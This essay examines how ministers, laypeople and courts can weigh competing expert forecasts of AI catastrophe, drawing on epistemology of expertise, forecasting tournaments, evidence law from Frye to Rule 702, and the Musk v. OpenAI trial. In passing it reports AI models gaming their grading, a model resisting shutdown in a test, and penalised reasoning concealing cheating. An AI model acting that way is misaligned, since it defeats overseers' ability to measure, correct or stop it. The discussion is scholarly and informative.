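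Comparing the experts' interests may help the minister a little. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then founded an AI company. Bengio works at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, and it might struggle to raise money if donors thought the danger was small. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. With nothing else to go on, the minister would have a reason to trust Hinton slightly more. However, Goldman warns of biases that affect whole fields, such as a habit of exaggerating the strength of evidence to attract funding, and an outsider would struggle to detect such a bias.

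None of the three has a track record on catastrophe, and their records on nearer-term questions are mixed. In 2016 Hinton overestimated AI when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2022 LeCun underestimated it when he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Neither mistake is much evidence about who is right on extinction.

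### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

The minister has found only a slight reason to prefer Hinton. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that laypeople can't apply Goldman's tests well enough to settle a persistent dispute, because doing so requires expertise.

The independence of experts is hard to judge because scientists have to rely on one another, and how much they should do so varies by field. A biologist can properly accept the theory of evolution partly on trust without being a blind follower. Someone who wants to discount a consensus as groupthink needs to know how much reliance is normal in that field.

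Even a good track record can be hard to interpret. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing. Experts can face the same difficulty. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but evidence also suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions.

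Levy compares laypeople who try to settle such disputes with *epistemic trespassers*, experts who pass judgement in a field outside their own. If we distrust trespassers because they lack the relevant skills, we should distrust laypeople at least as much. In Levy's view, people mostly use Goldman's tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will tend to trust its professors. People who reject climate science likewise tend to trust experts from institutions they already trust, so telling them to check credentials more carefully won't help.

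Extending trust is even less useful in the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, because the same institutions have honoured both. A minister who trusts the committee that gave them the Turing Award has as much reason to trust one as the other.

Levy's argument is persuasive against using the tests to choose which expert to believe, but less persuasive against using them to find that no expert is clearly more credible than the others. A layperson can see that all three have the same prize, and that none has a record of predicting catastrophes, without understanding neural networks. Levy also accepts that the tests filter out some unreliable speakers. When an interviewer asked the film director James Cameron about the danger in 2023, he said he had warned people in 1984, referring to *The Terminator*. A minister can set that opinion aside without any expertise in AI.

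Levy would rather improve the signals laypeople rely on than give laypeople more advice. As societies grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules made it safer to deal with strangers. Levy wants similar mechanisms to give reliable sources a wider audience than charlatans. This could work for vaccines, where specialists can identify many charlatans. On AI catastrophe, Hinton and LeCun disagree, so whoever designed the mechanism would first have to decide which of them was the reliable source.

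### Estimates without workings

Another complaint is that prominent people offer probabilities without reasoning that others can inspect. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, calls this *black-box expertise*. One example is the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy, which drew on a private database and more than 100 unnamed experts. Another is Paul Christiano's much-quoted remark that there might be a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe shortly after AI reaches human level. Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, so many people would consider him an expert, but Boyd objects that he doesn't explain how he reached that number.

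Experts' workings are useful even to laypeople who can't follow them. Boyd argues that laypeople judge experts partly by whether they give reasons and respond to criticism. If an expert does neither, their estimate looks much like anyone else's. News reports can make this worse. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Time (2025) describes how journalists often can't check what experts tell them and use quotations as a kind of evidence, which leaves the burden of proof with the person quoted. A reader might therefore see Christiano's figure in ten articles without finding his reasons in any of them.

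Boyd calls the basis of Christiano's opinions completely opaque, which is too harsh. A year earlier, Christiano had published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another well-known writer on AI risk. He also gave a reason when he warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

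Other researchers can check part of this, as the experiments on reward hacking show. But they can't check his inference from that part to a *high* risk of takeover, since someone could agree with everything he says about training and still put the chance at 2 per cent.

It is also unclear whether Christiano has become more worried. His earlier figure was for a catastrophe soon after human-level AI, whenever that arrives. The recent warning is about a takeover by a certain date, and "high" could mean 15 per cent or 60 per cent.

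The deadline makes the warning easier to test. Suppose the minister has two advisers and thinks each is equally likely to be right. One puts the chance of a takeover by November 2029 at 40 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. If the date passes without a takeover, the minister's confidence in the second adviser should rise from 50 to 62 per cent (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.60)). That isn't much to learn in three years, and if there were a takeover, the minister might be unable to act on what it showed.

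Borrowed numbers are also hard to use. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay, argues that opinions people adopt by deferring to others lack the detail that produced them, so people can't act on them effectively or update them correctly. A minister who had simply adopted Christiano's 50 per cent wouldn't know whether a better way of catching AI systems that cheat should reduce it to 45 per cent or to 5.

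### Should people defer to Yudkowsky?

People who worry about AI risk also have to decide how much to defer to their own leading figures. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, defines deferring as adopting someone else's view over your own, or instead of taking the time to form one. Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and by 2022 he was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argues that people should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

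Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by around 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power creating an AI that could rewrite its own code. He suggested economic output might then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and AI progress has since depended on enormous amounts of both.

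Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples, and later conceded that he had not done enough to show how they should affect the weight people give Yudkowsky's views. A list of Yudkowsky's successes would leave a different impression. For example, he was among the first to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous, long before most AI researchers took the idea seriously.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made roughly this point in a reply to the post. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people without a mixed record have mostly never made a bold claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought that deferring on such large questions is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had proved unusually good at finding them.

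Garfinkel answered that being original is different from having accurate probabilities. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are too confident. Garfinkel added that his intended readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

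Both seem right, because they have different kinds of help in mind. Ngo gives a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but not to adopt his number.

In a later essay, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) suggests deferring to people's advice about what to do rather than to their probabilities. This has some appeal for a minister, who has to choose policies. But when the advisers recommend different policies, the minister still has to decide how much influence to give each one.

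### A report without a verdict

Some expert help requires much less deference from laypeople. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair an international report on the safety of advanced AI, according to a government notice. The second edition came out in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel, whose members came from countries as different as China, Kenya and Germany, gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment through their nominees but could not veto anything.

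The report summarises evidence about what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can make them safer. It doesn't endorse any particular policy. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists continued improvement in AI capabilities among the report's findings. The series has described wide disagreement among experts about loss of control, without adopting a probability of its own.

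Readers still have to trust the writers to describe studies accurately and not to leave out inconvenient ones. LeCun's supporters might object that Bengio has taken a side in the dispute. The panel gives some protection, since members with very different political loyalties might complain about a one-sided summary. Other researchers can also look up the studies. The writers could summarise the evidence correctly even if they were all wrong about catastrophe.

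Experts can also help by breaking the dispute into parts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses conversations about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast and sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. For instance, whether a model resisted being switched off in a particular test is a factual question, and whether designers can control what goals such systems end up with is a causal one. Whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to run the world while people lived comfortably is partly a definitional question and partly a moral one. More experiments would help answer the factual question and perhaps the causal one, but not the definitional one.

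### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute went further and had the two sides look together for the sources of their disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's estimates much. The follow-up, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), ran for eight weeks in 2023 with eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The researchers asked them to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

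| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

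The sceptics, like the other group, strongly expected powerful AI this century. They also had some concern about the next thousand years. The two groups gave fairly close estimates for "severe negative effects" over that period, which included a major fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. They disagreed much more about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

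Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of it to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as humans' arrival was for large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

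One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even one of the best questions in the project would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average.

A made-up example shows why one answer may not help much. A sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that evaluators will find such abilities. The sceptic will move to 5.5 per cent if they do and 0.5 per cent if they don't. A worried colleague puts the risk at 20 per cent, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that evaluators will find such abilities, and will move to 25 per cent if they do and 15 per cent if they don't. Their estimates are 19 percentage points apart now, and will be 19.5 points apart if the evaluators find the abilities and 14.5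 if they don't, although both people will have changed their minds sensibly.

The project can't show which group is right. Staff at the charity Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants, who may not be typical of concerned specialists. But a minister who reads the results can learn what each side expects and what would change its mind, without first deciding which side to trust.

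### What to do before anyone knows who is right

A minister who can't tell whose forecasts are accurate can still get a reliable account of the dispute, because each side can confirm that the account describes its view correctly. But the minister has little basis for adopting a forecast or deciding how much weight to give it.

Understanding the dispute can also help with some decisions. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that evaluations of dangerous abilities would affect their views. A minister could therefore pay for independent evaluations and ask both groups beforehand what the government should do about each possible result, without having to choose between their estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent.

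Measures with serious downsides are harder to decide on. Suppose that a long halt to the training of the most powerful models would halve the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The halt would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points on the concerned group's median estimate, but by 0.06 points, or about 170 times less, on the sceptics' estimate. Even a 0.06 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to nearly five million expected deaths, and many of the sceptics thought their own estimates worryingly high. But a halt could also cause deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, and doctors and economists may know more about those harms than anyone who forecasts AI catastrophe.

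## How do courts decide who may testify as an expert?

Ordinary witnesses tell the court what they saw or heard. Expert witnesses may also give opinions, for example that a drug caused a birth defect. The judge must decide whether a witness may testify as an expert before the jury decides what happened. Judges therefore need a test of expertise they can apply before anyone knows the truth, and the truth-linked definition can't provide one.

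Courts have difficulty deciding who is an expert because each side chooses and pays its own experts, who usually contradict each other, and the judge is a layperson in the field. American courts have been refining their test for admitting experts for a century, and parts of it now resemble each of the main accounts of expertise.

### A lie detector in 1923

The oldest element comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a decision by the D.C. Circuit appeals court. James Frye had confessed to a murder and then withdrawn the confession. At trial, his lawyers wanted to call William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who believed that a rise in systolic blood pressure could reveal a lie. Marston had tested Frye this way and concluded that he was innocent. The appeals court held that the basis of an expert's testimony must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".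 Physiologists and psychologists did not yet generally accept Marston's test, so the court upheld the trial judge's decision to keep it from the jury. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), most jurisdictions have replaced this standard but some still use it.

The general acceptance test resembles the social account, since the judge only has to find out what a group of people think. But those people must be specialists, and they must accept the method rather than the person, so Marston's reputation would not have been enough.

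The test is easy to apply, but it would have excluded Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists rejected during his lifetime. Its results also depend on how the judge defines the field. Marston might have passed if the field had been people who gave blood-pressure tests for a living. Machine-learning researchers have no generally accepted method of estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, so a judge who treated them as the relevant field would have to exclude every forecast, including any good ones.

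### The Daubert factors

The U.S. Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys had been born with malformed limbs, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and said none had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies. The lower courts had rejected the eight experts' testimony because their methods were not generally accepted.

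The justices observed that Federal Rule of Evidence 702, in force since 1975, did not mention general acceptance. It allowed experts to testify if their specialised knowledge would help the *trier of fact*, meaning whoever decides the facts of the case, often a jury. The justices interpreted this to mean that the judge must check whether the testimony is reliable as well as relevant, and they suggested some questions to ask about a scientific method:

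- Can people test it, and have they done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and are there standards for using it?
- Is it generally accepted among the relevant scientists?

None of these factors is decisive, and a judge may consider others. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* calls the guidance "sensible, but vague".

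The error rate is the factor closest to the truth-linked account. Suppose a laboratory is tested on 1,000 samples whose origin the organisers already know, and gets 20 wrong. A judge then knows that the method is right 98 per cent of the time on such samples, even without knowing whether it is right in the case at hand. This applies Goldman's use of track records to a method instead of a person.

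The requirement that testimony should help the jury resembles the novice-oriented account. The justices said the testimony must also *fit* the dispute. In their example, an astronomer's knowledge of the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there is good reason to think the moon affects behaviour. Similarly, a researcher who had measured how often a monitor catches planted misbehaviour might help a jury decide whether a company had supervised its AI model properly, but it wouldn't follow that the researcher could help it estimate the chance of human extinction.

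A court would have good reason to turn away Shyler, the chemist who makes discoveries but can't explain them to laypeople. She would still be an expert on chemistry, but her job as a witness would be to explain it to laypeople.

### Research that nobody was paid to do for a trial

The Supreme Court sent the Bendectin case back to the federal appeals court in California, which had to apply the new factors. The judges there complained that they now had to settle disputes between well-credentialed scientists on questions where there was no scientific consensus. Judges in this position face the same problem as Goldman's layperson, but they aren't allowed to suspend judgement.

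The judges considered how the experts had come to their opinions. They said an important sign of reliability was whether the testimony grew out of research the experts had done independently of the lawsuit. None of the families' experts claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before someone hired them to testify in this or a related case, and none had published their Bendectin work in a scientific journal.

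This test resembles the research-oriented account because it favours people who were already trying to answer a field's open questions, but the judges adopted it partly to guard against bias. Someone who reaches a conclusion before anyone offers to pay for it is less likely to have chosen it to please a client. A brilliant researcher who first studied a drug for a lawsuit could meet Croce's definition and still do worse on this test than a mediocre one who had studied the drug for years. Many people who estimate the risk from AI began long before any lawsuit, so they would pass, though they may have other interests in the answer that the test would not detect.

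The judges also explained that the families had to prove that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the boys' injuries, which meant showing that the drug more than doubled the rate of such defects. If 10 in every 10,000 babies have the defects anyway, and 15 in every 10,000 do when their mothers took the drug, the drug accounts for only 5 of the 15 cases, or 33 per cent. Most of the families' experts would say only that Bendectin could have caused the defects. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995) records that the court ruled the testimony inadmissible.

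### From mice to an electrician

The Supreme Court had told judges to examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. This proved hard in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). LSU Law's *Evidentiary rulings under Daubert standard are to be reviewed* describes Joiner as a Georgia electrician who developed lung cancer after working with transformer oils containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. Joiner had also smoked and had a family history of cancer, and so claimed that PCBs had *promoted* the disease.

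Joiner's experts cited a study in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. But Joiner was an adult, had been exposed to much less, and had a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited studies of workers, one of which didn't mention PCBs. These studies didn't support the experts' conclusion about Joiner's cancer, even though there was nothing obviously wrong with using studies of animals or workers as a method.

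The justices upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, they held that a court need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or unsupported word. A judge may decide that there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. This is close to Thomas Grundmann's view that experts need both superior evidence and skill in reasoning from it. It also resembles Boyd's complaint about black-box expertise, since a judge cannot assess the gap when an expert gives only a number.

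Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same kind of gap. Experiments show that penalising a model's written reasoning can hide cheating, but some future models may differ from today's as much as people differ from mice. Every inference from data to the future has some gap, and the justices didn't say how large a gap is too large. They left that to trial judges, whom appeals courts may overrule only for abusing their discretion. Two judges can therefore disagree about the same witness, and both decisions can stand. The witness knows just as much in both courtrooms, so a ruling that lets someone testify can't be what makes them an expert.

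### Tyres, perfume and astrology

Many experts are not scientists. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) arose after a minivan's tyre burst and a passenger died. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, was an engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years. He looked for four physical signs that a driver had run a tyre with too little air. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. This tyre showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson thought most of them too slight to count. He could not tell from the same inspection whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

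The Supreme Court ruled that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience. Judges may use the *Daubert* factors where appropriate. If a perfume tester claims to recognise 140 odours at a sniff, for instance, a judge can ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's method. In general, an expert must be as rigorous in court as specialists are in their ordinary work. The justices upheld the exclusion of Carlson's testimony, noting that there was no evidence that anyone else in the industry used the two-sign rule.

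If judges only compared testimony with ordinary practice in the expert's field, they would admit Collins's experts on astrology, who are as careful in court as in their usual work. The justices anticipated this problem. They said that general acceptance doesn't help show that testimony is reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave the example of "so-called generally accepted principles of astrology or necromancy". A judge who follows this advice can't rely only on practitioners' opinion of their own field.

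Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, quotes guidance from 2000 that witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is enough to support the conclusion, and how they have applied it to the facts. Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, could easily do this for a question about training them. It would be harder for a question about AI catastrophe, which no one has experienced.

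### The rule since 2023

Rule 702 now includes most of what these cases added. A witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so there is no need for a doctorate. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces has published the text with the latest changes marked. The side offering the witness must show that it is "more likely than not" that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the trier of fact;
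- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of these to the case.

The first condition is about the audience, and the other three are about how the expert reached the opinion. None of the four requires recognition by other people, though a judge may treat such recognition as evidence that a method is reliable.

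The words "more likely than not" took effect in December 2023, after six years of work, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Furman explains that many courts had treated the rule's requirements as matters of *weight*, meaning how much the jury should believe the testimony, when they should have used them to decide whether the jury should hear it at all. For example, a judge might have admitted an opinion based on three patients and left the other side to point out the small number. Now the judge must first decide whether three patients are enough.

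The change to the last condition is aimed at experts who claim more than their methods can support. In its explanatory note, the committee advises forensic experts not to say they are 100 per cent certain if their method is subjective.

### Do judges understand the factors?

Chief Justice William Rehnquist disagreed with part of *Daubert*. One of his concerns was that judges would struggle with the idea that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, or open to refutation by tests. He wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by this, and he suspected that some trial judges would be too.

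Sophia Gatowski and colleagues tested this suspicion in a survey of 400 state trial judges, published in 2001. About nine in ten thought that screening expert evidence was a proper job for a judge. The researchers asked them what each *Daubert* factor meant and counted how many gave answers that clearly showed they understood it:

| Factor | Judges who clearly understood it |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 6% |
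| Error rate | 4% |
| Peer review and publication | 71% |
| General acceptance | 82% |

These figures may understate what judges can do in a real case, where lawyers explain the concepts and there is time to read. But the pattern is evidence against the hope that *Daubert* made courts pay more attention to whether experts' conclusions are true and less to their standing. Judges had the best understanding of the two factors that depend on other people's approval, and the worst understanding of error rates, the factor most closely linked to accuracy. A judge who doesn't know what an error rate is is unlikely to notice when a witness has none. Studies of published decisions from the same period suggested that judges still relied more on general acceptance than on the newer factors.

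Some expert witnesses misunderstand error rates. *Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for his method's error rate. The expert said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted".

### Predicting murder

Courts have also dealt with experts who predict the future. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), decided ten years before *Daubert*, concerned Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted of murdering a police officer. Before the jury could sentence him to death, it had to decide whether he would probably commit further violent crimes. The state called two psychiatrists who had never examined him. Lawyers described a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history, and the psychiatrists said what such a man would do. One of them, Dr James Grigson, told the jury there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance of more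 violence, according to one of the Court's opinions.

The American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong in at least two cases out of three. The majority still upheld Barefoot's death sentence, and Texas executed him in 1984. The majority reasoned that rejecting all such predictions would cast doubt on predictions that people constantly make in other settings. It added that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that Barefoot's lawyers had been free to tell the jury that psychiatrists were unreliable.

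Someone can be wrong most of the time and still provide information, so that remark is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 prisoners will be violent again, and a psychiatrist identifies 210 as dangerous, of whom 70 are. Two-thirds of the predictions are wrong, yet a prisoner on the psychiatrist's list has a 33 per cent chance of being violent, compared with 10 per cent for prisoners in general. A psychiatrist with this record could honestly have told the jury that the risk was one in three, but could not have defended Grigson's figure of 100 per cent.

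My figures assume that the psychiatrist has some skill, which Justice Harry Blackmun doubted. In his *Barefoot* dissent, he argued that a layperson with the relevant statistics could predict violence at least as well as a psychiatrist, and that jurors would be too impressed by a doctor's certainty to discount it. He later wrote the *Daubert* opinion. *Their Futures So Full of Dread* (2024) calls *Barefoot* the most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

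*Barefoot* was about whether the Constitution forbade the testimony, so it didn't apply Rule 702. Applying stricter rules to similar testimony, Texas's highest criminal court ruled in 2010 that a trial judge should not have admitted a psychiatrist's prediction of violence, partly because the psychiatrist had never checked whether any earlier predictions had come true. The court still let the death sentence stand because it thought the testimony had made no difference.

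The association could give an error rate because researchers had followed people after psychiatrists predicted that they would be violent. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such rate because there are no outcomes to check. Their defenders could repeat the majority's argument that critics are free to point this out. But critics did point out the problem at Barefoot's trial, and the jury still sentenced him to death.

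### Bite marks

When courts considered bite-mark analysis, they asked the wrong people whether the method was generally accepted. Forensic dentists compare photographs of a wound with a suspect's teeth. In 1975 a California appeals court let dentists testify that a defendant's teeth matched a wound on a victim's nose, while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people this way. Other courts followed. Forensic dentists soon had a certifying board, and for decades they testified that particular people had made particular marks.

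An Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder in 1992 after a forensic dentist testified that Krone's teeth matched a bite mark on the victim. Krone was sentenced to death, then to life in prison after a second trial. In 2002, DNA evidence pointed to another man, and Krone went free.

Scientists from outside the field have since found little support for the claims of bite-mark analysis. A 2009 National Academy of Sciences report found no scientific basis for identifying one person from a bite mark to the exclusion of all others. In a later study, 39 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite. In 2022, a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, found no good evidence for the field's basic assumptions, including that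 people's front teeth leave unique patterns and that skin records them accurately.

Forensic dentists met several social criteria for expertise: their peers recognized them, clients asked for their opinions, and courts had accepted them for decades. The independence test from the Bendectin case would not have exposed them, because the judges exempted forensic fields, whose main work is in the courtroom. Testing the method on bites from known people would have exposed them, if judges had insisted on it.

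*How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* argues that judges should look to the broader scientific community. This would have helped with bite marks, because statisticians and other scientists can assess whether a matching method works without being dentists. It might help less with AI catastrophe. Field's survey suggests that many machine-learning specialists outside alignment research don't know alignment researchers' arguments well, so their lack of acceptance would be weak evidence that the arguments are bad. But a judge who asked only alignment researchers whether their arguments were sound would risk repeating the mistake made with bite marks.

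### Necessary or just helpful?

Canadian courts admit expert evidence only if it is relevant, is necessary to help the judge or jury decide the facts, comes from a properly qualified expert, and doesn't break any other rule of evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada set this test in *R. v. Mohan* (1994), where a paediatrician was accused of sexually assaulting four patients. The defence offered a psychiatrist who would have said that only someone with certain abnormal characteristics would commit such crimes, and that the defendant didn't have them. The Court upheld the exclusion of this testimony because nothing showed that psychiatrists could reliably recognise the people who commit such crimes.

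The necessity requirement is a stricter version of the novice-oriented condition. American courts require an expert to help the jury, but Canadian courts require an expert to provide something that the judge or jury could not work out from ordinary knowledge and experience. This would exclude Loren, the grandmother who knows roughly how fish breathe, and anyone else who tells jurors what they already know. The court was concerned that jurors may treat a witness with impressive credentials and technical language as practically infallible. In *White Burgess* (2015), the same court added that experts must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence. This makes an aspect of honesty a condition of testifying, much as Uygun Tunç makes it a condition of scientific expertise.

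A related problem is evidence from AI systems that no human expert vouches for. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence in American federal courts, but the committee responsible held the proposal back for redrafting in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that this put the rule more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider rulemaking project. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that Ontario is drafting its own rules.

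The American redraft would let a low error rate compensate when nobody can explain how a system reached its answer. That fits the truth-linked account better than Croce's, since Denny, who memorised the answers to 10,000 exam questions, also had a very low error rate but could not explain the answers.

### Fit to be heard

A judge can admit expert testimony without deciding that it is true. Under *Daubert*, cross-examination and contrary evidence are the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", and the jury may still reject everything the expert said. Under guidance on Rule 702, the side calling an expert needs to show only that the opinion is reliable, a lower standard than showing that it is correct. The guidance also allows a judge to admit experts who use competing methods from the same field.

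When a judge admits one expert for each side and the two contradict each other, at least one of their opinions is false, even if the judge applied the rule correctly. Jurors therefore can't treat the fact that an expert was allowed to testify as a reason to adopt the expert's opinion. In Keren and others' terms, the judge has found that the witness has enough expertise to be worth hearing, but the jury still has to decide whether the witness has authority on the question.

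A judge may exclude a true opinion from a leading specialist because it has no bearing on the dispute, so exclusion isn't a finding that the expert is wrong. This matters for testimony about human extinction from AI, which one side offered in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a case about a company's obligations.

Courts can also exclude every expert on one side and still decide the case, because the law determines who loses when the evidence is too weak. The Bendectin families lost because they had to prove that the drug caused the injuries, and the manufacturer did not have to prove it was safe. Governments have no agreed rule of this kind for AI. If a minister decided that no forecast of catastrophe was reliable enough to consider, someone would still have to decide whether developers must show their systems are safe or critics must show they are dangerous.

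## What happened when testimony on AI extinction was offered in court?

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and provided most of its early money. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury whose verdict would be advisory. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), the claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted the defendants to give the non-profit up to $150 billion, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs.

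Neither claim required anyone to decide whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But Musk argued that OpenAI's founders had set it up to develop AI safely, and that the pursuit of profit had led it away from that purpose. His lawyers therefore called Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had signed the 2014 newspaper warning with Stephen Hawking, as their only expert on AI itself. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* describes his job as giving the jury background and establishing that the technology is dangerous enough to worry about.

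Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Such a fee is normally a reason for suspicion, but Russell had been warning publicly about AI for more than a decade before the trial. He would therefore have done well on the test from the Bendectin case, which favours experts who formed their views before a lawsuit.

### Four opinions

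Russell's written report to the court contained four opinions. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all of them, and she excluded one.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the case | Allowed |
| Without more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and effects on whole systems | Irrelevant to the case | Allowed |
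| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Based only on Russell's word and an anonymous news article | Allowed |
| The risks could become catastrophic if people don't deal with them adequately | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

OpenAI's lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed during the case, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. That was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it didn't make Russell's testimony more reliable, since people can sign a one-sentence statement without a method for estimating the risk. Altman's signature was better evidence of what he believed, which the jury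 could learn without an expert on AI.

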